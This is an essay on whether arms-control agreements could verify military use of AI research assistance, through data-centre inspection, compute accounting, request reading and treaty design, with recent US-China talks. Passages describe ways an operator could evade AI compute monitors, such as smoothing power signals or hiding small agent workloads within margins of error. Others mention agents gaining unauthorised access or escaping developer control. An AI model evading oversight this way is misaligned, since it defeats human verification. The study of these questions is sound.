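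At best, the cartel would limit the use of AI in research much less than its use inside weapons. An inspector could look for a watermark in a missile's AI guidance system, but a missile that engineers only designed with AI's help would contain no AI to inspect. The members could require their weapons laboratories to use only watermarked models, but a laboratory that wanted to break the rule would use an ordinary commercial one. If an inspector found that model on the laboratory's computers, it would be the same model that universities and drug companies use.

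## What could an inspector learn from a data centre?

An inspector who cannot tell what a model is for might still learn a lot from the data centre where it runs. AI chips are expensive, come from a few factories and use so much electricity that a large data centre is hard to overlook. Several research groups have therefore asked what inspectors could check in data centres if rival governments agreed to limit AI.

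*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "layers" of checks, each of which could in principle expose a violation on its own. Chip makers could build in security features that record what each chip does. Inspectors could install network taps, which copy some of the data that passes between chips, or sensors that measure electric power and other physical signs. They could also run programmes for whistleblowers and interview staff, and intelligence agencies could continue spying. The checks that rely on people could begin fairly soon, but the technical ones need a lot of development. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that most methods are years from being ready, but that inspectors with good physical access could often manage without the most advanced tools.

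Inspectors also have to avoid learning too much. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes the ideal scheme as one that proves a state is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. This is much easier for some questions than for others, and the table lists them in rough order of difficulty.

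| What the inspector wants to know | How to find out | How ready the method is |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there? | Visits, cameras, records of where chips went | Usable now, if the state allows visits |
| Are they running? | Electricity meters | Mostly ordinary equipment |
| Are they training a model or running one? | Patterns in the power supply, limits on data links | Early research |
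| How large is a training run? | Accounting for the chips' time, repeating parts of the work | Detailed proposals, little testing against a determined state |
| Which model is giving the answers? | Repeating answers, cryptographic proofs, signed records from chips | Early prototypes |
| What are the answers for? | Reading the requests, asking people | No reliable method |

### Chips and electricity

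Counting chips takes little technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and leave security cameras to check that nobody removes any. Chips could also report their own location by measuring how long messages take to travel to servers around the world. That would remove the need for visits, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

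Undeclared data centres are harder to find. Infrared satellite images may help, but a state could build underground or underwater, or spread the work over many small sites. Both reports therefore favour tracking the chips, starting at the factories. Baker and colleagues would check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Chips already in circulation are a problem for this plan, because Nvidia alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024.

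Inspectors could find out whether the chips are running by putting a meter on the unit that supplies power to each server. They would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. They could read the meters on site, with the operator watching, as nuclear inspectors do with their instruments. The result is a number of chip-hours, the unit cloud companies use to bill customers, so it reveals little that is secret.

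### Training or inference

Training and inference have different patterns of power use. In training, thousands of chips work on the same step, exchange results and begin the next step together, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In inference, people send requests at different times, so the rises and falls largely cancel out.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes a statistical test that looks for this rhythm in the power use of a whole facility. The test assumes that inference has no such rhythm, so an inference service that had one could cause false alarms. An operator might also remove the sign of training by smoothing out only the frequencies near the rhythm, which would leave the rest of the power signal looking normal.

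Inspectors could also measure much closer to the chips, for example the electric current that flows into them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) concerns this current and cites a set of measurements from Nvidia's H200 chips, including cases where the experimenters hid training inside what they declared as inference. This is the right kind of test, because a state that breaks an agreement will try to hide the breach.

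Scher and Thiergart doubt that power measurements alone would be enough against a state. They are more hopeful about making training impractical. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections to each other but only slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers, but not the far larger updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Operators could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

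Even a perfect test would show an inspector only whether a data centre was doing training or inference. Developers increasingly use inference to generate training data, and Baker and colleagues consider the distinction too coarse to verify most of the rules they have in mind. It matters even less for research assistance, because a weapons laboratory can get a lot of help from a model without training anything.

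### Accounting for the chips' time

To find out how large a training run was, inspectors could ask the operator to declare all its work and then check that the work explains all the chip-hours. This is compute accounting. In one version that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector calculates

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (*r* × *u*)

where *r* is the number of operations a chip could do in an hour at its rated speed and *u* is the share of that speed it reaches in practice.

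Suppose 10,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second, run for 30 days. That makes 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares a training run of 8.64 × 10^24 operations. If the inspector assumes that the chips reached 40 percent of their rated speed, the run accounts for 6 million chip-hours and leaves 1.2 million, or a sixth of the total, unexplained. The operator may have used them for something secret, or its software may have been less efficient than the inspector assumed. At 33 percent of the rated speed, the same run would have taken all 7.2 million.

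Inspectors could narrow the gap by studying the operator's equipment, or by checking whether the detailed pattern of power use fits the declared work. Baker and colleagues still expect a margin of error, and think methods based on outside measurements suit agreements in which a small share of undeclared work does little harm.

The inspector must also confirm that the declared run took place. One way is to repeat randomly chosen parts of it on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both governments guard. The inspecting side supplies and secures the machines, and the inspected side controls what information leaves the room. Another is to record all the traffic in and out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests storing only the time and a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.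 If the inspector later asks about a particular hour, the operator must show that its declared work matches the stored codes. The paper explicitly excludes the questions of which work an agreement should allow and whether the declared work complies.

### Which model gives the answers

An agreement might allow some models and prohibit others. An inspector could check compliance by taking a request and its answer, giving the same request to the approved model on a trusted cluster, and comparing the two answers. But a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. Some of the randomness is deliberate, and some comes from rounding, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles and think engineers could remove each fairly easily.

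Chips could also sign a record of which model they ran. This would be the most precise method, but the inspector would have to trust the chips' security. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. If existing AI chips turned out to be insecure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a cryptographic approach for companies that sell access to models. A proof would disclose information including the request, the visible answer and the length of the model's hidden reasoning. The customer already knows the request, but a foreign inspector would not. A scheme that protects the seller's secrets from the customer could therefore still expose the customer's secrets to an inspector.

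If all this worked, an inspector at Los Alamos could establish that the laboratory was running one of OpenAI's models, a fact the laboratory announced in 2025.

### Two hundred chips among a hundred thousand

A data centre can also do a lot of research with very few of its chips. Suppose a weapons programme runs 1,000 AI agents day and night, and each produces 50 tokens a second. The model has 200 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for any one token. Each active parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The agents therefore need

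1,000 × 50 × 2 × 200 billion = 2 × 10^16 operations a second.

Chips rarely come close to their rated speed when they produce text, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. If chips rated at 10^15 operations a second run at 10 percent of that speed, the programme needs 200 of them, which is 0.2 percent of the chips in a data centre with 100,000.

A monitor built to find large training runs would not detect these chips. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips over several months. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, 5 to 10 times the share the agents would use. At 2 × 10^16 operations a second, the agents would take about 160 years to reach 10^26 operations, the training threshold in the Biden administration's rule on model weights.

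The estimate counts only what the agents write, but they would also have to read papers, code and results. Ten times as many agents would need 2,000 chips, which is still only 2 percent of the site. The accounting example left a sixth of the chip-hours unexplained. At a site this large, that would be enough for about 80 programmes of the size originally estimated.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small uses of a frontier model could fall within the sensors' margin of error. They think network taps or security features in the chips might detect such uses if the developer encrypted the weights so that only monitored chips could read them. This could work for a closed model but would not for an open-weight one, because the programme could download a copy and run it elsewhere.

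The programme also would not need a large data centre. By Baker and colleagues' conversion, about 600 high-end gaming cards have the arithmetic power of 200 H100 chips, though linking them together to run a large model would be awkward. To rule out a hidden site of this size, inspectors would have to track equipment that shops sell to the public.

The programme could even declare its chips honestly. The operator would report that the chips were running an approved model, and every check so far would confirm it.

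### What the answers are for

The number of chips, the size of a training run and the identity of a model are facts about machines and calculations. They don't reveal the purpose of an answer, because the same calculation can serve a space capsule or a warhead, as in the heat-shield project.

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this with a treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not another, the SS-25, although both had the same first stage. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, but an AI model's weights and code offer no comparable signal. The article is mainly about whether a military model will obey orders, but the comparison applies at least as well to research, because military and civilian researchers can send a model identical requests.

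Miles Brundage, who also worked on Baker's report, writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that signals visible from outside are unlikely, on their own, to show whether computing power serves civilian or military purposes. But he sees some hope in combining hardware with software. For example, a special device could confirm that certain features of an AI system had not changed, while inspectors examined the software more directly. He also suggests accounting for enough of a country's computing power that the unexplained remainder, which he calls "dark compute", falls to an acceptable level.

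Combined checks could verify, for example, that a laboratory used only an approved model and never switched off a filter against questions about warheads. But their value would depend on the filter, which would have to recognise warhead work in requests like the ones in the heat-shield project. Accounting has a similar weakness, because an operator can truthfully explain every chip-hour as "materials research" without revealing what the materials are for.

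### Reading the requests

An inspector could learn most directly what the models are used for by reading what people ask them. In a commercial data centre, this would also expose much that is unrelated to weapons research. A drug company's requests could reveal which disease it is working on and which molecules have failed. A chip maker's might contain an unfinished design, and a law firm's might mention an unannounced merger. Baker and colleagues also mention medical records and classified intelligence, and note that some AI companies offer not to keep customers' data. A weapons laboratory's questions would be sensitive even without the answers, because they would show what its scientists don't know.

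Storing the requests would cost around 0.01 percent as much as processing them. To protect the stored requests, Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them for only a few days, having large customers store their own, or keeping only a random sample.

Inspectors who read only a sample of conversations see fewer secrets but may miss violations. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 conversations with its models in a month, and 20 of them concern a prohibited warhead. Inspectors who read 1 percent at random have an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 20. If they read 10 percent, the chance rises to 88 percent, but they also read about 10,000 conversations, nearly all of them about secrets that the agreement allows the laboratory to keep. They would still have to recognise a prohibited conversation among those they read.

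An AI inspector might do better because it could read everything inside a sealed computer, report only whether it had found a violation, and then have its memory erased. Baker and colleagues consider this possible in future but don't know when such a system would be reliable enough. Like any classifier that looks for something rare, it would also be prone to false alarms, and one could lead to a false accusation that a nuclear-armed state had broken a treaty.

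The laboratory's scientists know what their work is for. Baker and colleagues suggest that staff regularly visit a building the inspectors control. All visits would last equally long, so nobody could tell who had reported something. This could work well for detecting a large secret training run, because many people would be involved and any of them might talk. Meta's paper on Llama 3, for example, lists 529 contributors. A group that designs warheads can be much smaller, and its government chooses the members carefully. If AI agents take over part of the work, even fewer people will know about it.

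### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, is more doubtful and thinks that a better monitor can leave less room for agreement.

His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. The analysis that detects an undeclared run can also find patterns in harmless data. A series of routine reports might show how often a laboratory experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computers are. The other side can store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. A government that fears this will hand over less, which leaves more doubt about whether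 it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home can then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

Daley supports the political part of this argument with the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept rather than a scientific finding. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

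His argument describes a real danger, but better monitoring can also help. Suppose a state will accept losing 8 units of secrecy a year. With the old tools, inspectors need ten visits a year and each reveals 1 unit, so the state refuses. New tools reduce the number of visits to four. If each visit now reveals 1.5 units, the total is 6 and the state can agree. If each reveals 3, the total is 12, which is even further above the state's limit than before. The outcome depends on whether the new tools reduce the access inspectors need by more than they increase what inspectors learn by accident.

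The history of test bans also offers some evidence against Daley's argument. He notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Better monitoring came before that agreement and probably made it easier to reach. Intelligence agencies will also use better analysis whether or not there is a treaty. A state that refuses inspections will therefore lose some of its secrets anyway, so letting inspectors in may expose fewer additional secrets than Daley's argument implies.

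His main proposal is "filterability", which means that the inspected party can check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He also wants experts to test how much a system reveals when inspectors use it repeatedly or combine its reports with other data. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a state, and that no such safeguard can limit what spies learn from other sources.

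*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a small test of a related idea, in which an AI system investigated a conversation and sent a report to the company that ran the service. The user and the company could retrieve identical copies of the report and the reason for sending it, and the report did not repeat the user's secret. This is encouraging, but an intelligence service would try much harder to get around such a system than anyone did in the test.

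Filterability suits the agreement in Daley's example because whether a training run was above the limit is separate from the laboratory's methods. It suits a limit on research assistance much less well. A sealed program might read every request at Los Alamos and report only "yes" or "no", and both governments might confirm that nothing else had left the building. But the program would still have to classify a simulation of hot air around a cone as work on an old warhead or a new one. If the governments disagreed about the classification, they could settle it only by looking at the request.

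## Which rules would work without telling the two uses apart?

If nobody can reliably tell a request about a space capsule from one about a warhead, governments could write rules that don't depend on the difference, as they did for nuclear explosions. India called its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, a peaceful one, and the Soviet Union used nuclear explosions for civil engineering. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty avoids arguments over such claims by prohibiting every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose. Civilians lost very little, because engineers can dig canals by other means. They would lose far more if a treaty took away AI research assistance, so most proposals restrict something else.

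The table compares five kinds of rule.

| Rule | What states forbid or declare | What others must observe | Who bears most of the cost | Effect on the heat-shield project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit or declare large models | Models or training runs above a certain size | Chips, electricity, training runs | Everyone who uses the models | The capsule and the warhead get the same help, perhaps from a weaker model |
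| Forbid purposes | Any work towards a prohibited weapon | What the work is for | Laboratories that have to explain their work | Depends on whether the warhead itself is illegal |
| Forbid acts | Certain ways of using weapons or AI | The act, usually afterwards | The victims of a violation | None |
| Control later physical steps | Tests, materials, orders | Explosions, launches, shipments | Makers and buyers of the controlled items | Research is free, but flight tests are not |
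| Make military systems recognisable | Military sites, models or weapon platforms | The agreed places and features | Armed forces | Inspectors count the missile and ignore the help |

### Limits on the largest models

States could agree to declare or limit every model above a certain size, much as American and Chinese export thresholds do under each country's own law. Inspectors would count chips and check how operators had used them.

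A declaration requires developers to do some paperwork and give up some secrecy, and it gives other governments a rough idea of how fast a rival is advancing. But it doesn't change the model the heat-shield engineer uses. Under a limit, everyone, including the warhead's designer, has a weaker model than they could have had.

A limit that applies to every field would take far more help from civilian research than from weapons research. Suppose weapons research receives 2 percent of all the help AI gives to research, and a limit reduces this help by a tenth in every field. For each hour of help that weapons designers lose, other researchers would lose 49. Governments might accept this if they feared the models themselves, for example because a more capable one could escape its developer's control. If the only aim were to slow missile development, the civilian loss would be far too large to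 justify the limit.

A limit on training compute might not slow weapons work much. It would stop developers from building larger models, but a weapons laboratory could keep using the ones it has, and it needs only a few hundred chips to run a thousand agents. Developers also learn to get better models from the same amount of compute, so a fixed limit would restrict capabilities less every year. The argument for a limit is stronger if future models could run a whole weapons project well, since states would then be giving up a capability they don't yet have.

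### Forbidden purposes

Two treaties prohibit purposes rather than technologies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bars states from developing or keeping biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". ("Prophylactic" means preventing disease, for instance with vaccines.) The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 counts any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for one, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical weapons.

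This wording is the general-purpose criterion, and it prevents states from escaping the ban by inventing something new. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not on any of the chemical treaty's lists at the time, but it was still a prohibited weapon. The criterion would also cover any of the drug-discovery software's 40,000 molecules if a state made it to use as a weapon. Both treaties prohibit development as well as production, so a member state that designs a nerve agent with an AI model is already breaking its promise.

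A ban on purposes would seem to require the judgement that is so difficult with AI. In chemistry, the treaty's wording on types and quantities makes that judgement easier because it gives inspectors something to measure. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, for example, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas. If a plant bought 100 tonnes in a year and sold enough ink to account for 80, inspectors could ask what happened to the other 20. The treaty's lists help decide which plants must declare their work and receive visits.

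The biological treaty has no inspectors, partly because quantities reveal less in biology. An army needs tonnes of chemical weapons to fight with them, and therefore a large plant to make them. But a laboratory can grow a dangerous amount of bacteria from a small sample, and can sterilise its equipment before an inspection.

The United States also had political reasons to accept a treaty without checks. By 1972 it had given up its biological weapons, which its leaders considered of little use in war, so the risk seemed low. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

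Governments finished the chemical treaty after the Cold War, when relations were better and Iraq had recently shown what chemical weapons could do. They then spent six years negotiating inspections for the biological treaty, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The Bush administration argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put defence and trade secrets at risk. Vaynman and Volpe found the same two problems in their dead zone.

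Research assistance is even harder to inspect than biology, because it leaves no substance to weigh.

A ban on helping with a new nuclear warhead also faces a legal difficulty, because no treaty in force between the United States, Russia and China prohibits them from designing one. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) would prohibit this, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. These states would have to agree that the warhead was illegal before they could forbid anyone to help with it.

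A ban on a purpose can still be useful without inspectors. It places little burden on honest laboratories, and it gives a scientist who receives an illegal order a clear reason to refuse or report it. But as the Soviet programme showed, a state can break such a ban for decades if its scientists keep quiet.

### Forbidden acts

In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe suggested rules on how states use AI instead of what AI they have. Such rules would apply to behaviour that is easier to see. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, an older example, prohibits using chemical and biological weapons in war but not owning them.

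States that rely on such a rule accept that they will discover violations only after the harm is done. Iraq had joined the protocol, but in the 1980s it attacked Iranian soldiers with mustard gas and nerve agents. United Nations investigators confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used, and Iraq went on using them until 1988.

A rule that forbids certain acts requires no inspection of laboratories and places no burden on researchers. It suits acts that leave evidence, such as an attack on a hospital's computers, provided other states are willing to respond. It is almost useless for the heat shield, because the first act that outsiders could observe and condemn might be the launch of the missile. Governments could define the forbidden act as using AI to design a warhead, but that happens out of sight in a laboratory, so they would in effect be forbidding a purpose again.

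### Tests, materials and orders

Turning a design into a weapon takes several physical steps, which other states can often see. Governments could therefore leave research unrestricted, whether or not it uses AI, and control the later steps.

Governments have applied such rules most thoroughly to nuclear weapons. The organisation that prepares for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs a worldwide network of stations that detect tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles in the air. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, although the treaty is not in force because the United States, China and several others have not ratified it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track uranium and plutonium, and they treat eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Both kinds of monitoring can be done without knowing whether a physicist used an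 AI model.

In biology, a similar opportunity arises when someone orders DNA. Many companies that make DNA compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks would obstruct a beginner trying to build a virus from its genetic sequence, however good the beginner's AI model was. But AI can weaken the sequence comparison. In 2025, Microsoft researchers used protein-design software to rewrite the sequences of toxins so that screening programs missed many of them, and then helped to improve the programs.

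North Korea's rocket launches led to a rule that applies regardless of a launch's purpose. In April 2009, the country launched what it called a satellite, on a rocket that could also serve as a step towards a long-range missile. Two months later, the United Nations Security Council demanded that it stop "any launch using ballistic missile technology", which includes satellite launches. North Korea has ignored this demand, but it could not hide the launches.

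For the heat shield, the equivalent step is a flight test. More than 140 states, though not China, have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, under which governments announce launches of both ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance. A stricter agreement could limit how many re-entry tests a country carries out. Suppose a new warhead needs 12 test flights and the agreement allows three a year. Testing would take four years, however quickly AI helps the engineers finish the design. If better simulations cut the number of flights to six, testing would take two years. A limit on tests would therefore work well against a programme that uses AI only for design, but less well against one that also uses AI to replace some of the tests.

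Space agencies would need an exception for capsules, which are easy to recognise by this stage.

These controls mainly burden test ranges, DNA companies, suppliers of materials and their customers. Most scientists who use AI would not notice them, which is a large advantage over a limit on models.

However, some weapons can be developed or improved without the visible steps. A program that breaks into a power grid needs no test range, and an army can install better guidance software in missiles it already owns. Controls on those steps also take effect late, so a state that stops before the first flight test still has the design and can resume the programme if the agreement collapses.

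### Military systems that look military

Hickey looks for lessons in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. They agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and destroyed 2,692. Inspectors counted missiles, read serial numbers and watched the destruction. The treaty banned these missiles whether they carried nuclear or conventional explosives, so inspectors did not have to make the difficult distinction between the two.

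Hickey thinks the treaty came about because both governments believed that these missiles made their relations less stable, and each was confident that it could recognise the other's missiles. He accepts that the United States and China have not agreed on which risks from foundation models they share. To bring them closer to these conditions, he proposes red lines for military competition, exchanges of information, remote monitoring and limits on weapon platforms (the vehicles and launchers that carry or fire weapons).

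Hickey's most original idea is a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies". The original Open Skies Treaty let states fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to photograph military forces. The digital version would let them examine what each other's models can do, using standard tests and expert searches for dangerous behaviour. Hickey thinks allies might be the first to try it. Testing a model that is already public would expose few secrets, but he expects states to be more careful with military models. A government might not want to reveal, for example, that its model can track a rival's mobile nuclear launchers.

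Such tests could show that a laboratory's model was good at calculating re-entry heat. That would tell a rival something about what the laboratory's weapons designers could achieve, without anyone having to decide what the model was for. But a state could submit a weaker model for testing and withhold the better one, and Hickey himself notes that software is easy to modify.

He considers limits on weapon platforms more practical than limits on models, because developers keep making models more general. He doesn't claim that platform limits would solve the problem of research, where he expects civilian and military models to be similar and states to resist limits because the work is so valuable. A platform limit would be valuable arms control, but it would restrict only how many missiles a state may have. The state's engineers could still use any model to improve them.

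States could try to make military research easier to recognise by doing it only at declared sites. If the United States and Russia agreed to do all their AI-assisted weapons research at named laboratories and let each other count the chips there, each would learn roughly how much computing power the other devoted to weapons without reading any requests to the models. But a laboratory that wanted more computing power could secretly rent it from a commercial data centre.

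Armed forces would bear most of the cost, because they would have to maintain separate equipment instead of buying what civilians use. The American government is instead combining civilian science and weapons research in the Genesis Mission.

### The case against an agreement

Some people think that governments shouldn't attempt any of this. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the case for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, and that applying this method to AI is a "category error" because AI is a general-purpose capability. A model can write a legal brief in the morning and help design a protein in the evening "with no inspectable change in inventory". (They disclose that Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part of the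 article that contains this argument, from ideas that came up in a conversation with it, and that they edited the text.)

They also expect China to cheat on a treaty. They think American courts would enforce it in the United States, but the Chinese Communist Party would block enforcement in China. They want the United States to keep chips, cloud access, software and expertise from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea without waiting for anyone's consent, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible.

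The argument about inventory is correct for research assistance, because a request about a warhead changes nothing that an inspector could count. But Dodge and Hochberg also claim that computing time is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". Researchers who favour monitoring compute, such as Baker and colleagues, disagree, and they have some good reasons. Their methods are mostly unfinished and would need states to cooperate, but they could eventually support a limit on large training runs.

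Dodge and Hochberg's own policy would also require someone to keep track of chips. They admit that some chips get past existing export controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought access to such chips through cloud services. Export controls have the advantage of not requiring China's permission, but they let American officials see much less than an inspector inside a Chinese data centre would.

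Their policy may also buy only limited time. They cite estimates that the American and allied advantage in chips and similar inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. If the advantage halves every five years, a quarter remains after ten. That much time could matter in a fast-moving field, but the United States would then face a rival that has its own supply of chips, with no agreement in place.

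Better verification technology can't fully solve the problem of cheating. Other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and still did not stop it. They lacked the political will, which more accurate inspectors would not have supplied. People who work on verification could reply that evidence at least gives governments a chance to act. The Soviet record gives some support to both views. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, but it destroyed its missiles under the INF Treaty while American inspectors watched. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a prohibited missile, so detecting a violation did not save the agreement.

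### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have begun talks on AI, but these have been much less ambitious than any of these treaties. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported a first exchange in September, alongside trade negotiations. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News says that Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it together.

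After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name President Trump prefers, while the Chinese government calls it AI.

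The channel is meant for accidents and attacks. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one government might alert the other if an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites. He says each would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and both would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert. As of 17 November, public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

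An incident channel between two countries can work without separating military from civilian use, because a runaway agent is a problem for both, whoever started it. But a model that quietly helps with a warhead would not count as such an incident, because it is doing what its user asked.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Bessent described the agenda on 10 November, he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and he mentioned the incident channel. He did not name research assistance. The closest topic is testing, which could include measuring how much a model helps with weapons.

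Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This rule would govern acts, but its scope is unclear because the first phrase covers far more than the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even with monitoring, an engineer who asks a model for help with a warhead would already meet the requirement for human involvement.

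Trump's position on regulation is unclear. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying after the summit that both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but VOA reports that he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". His administration is still pursuing part of the policy that Dodge and Hochberg recommend. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

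Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit may already have achieved close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The governments set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Three days before the November round, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If they did, they could compare how each tests a model's ability to help with weapons research, and perhaps agree on tests that every developer should run. They could do this without opening their weapons laboratories, but neither government would learn what the other's laboratories were doing with the models.
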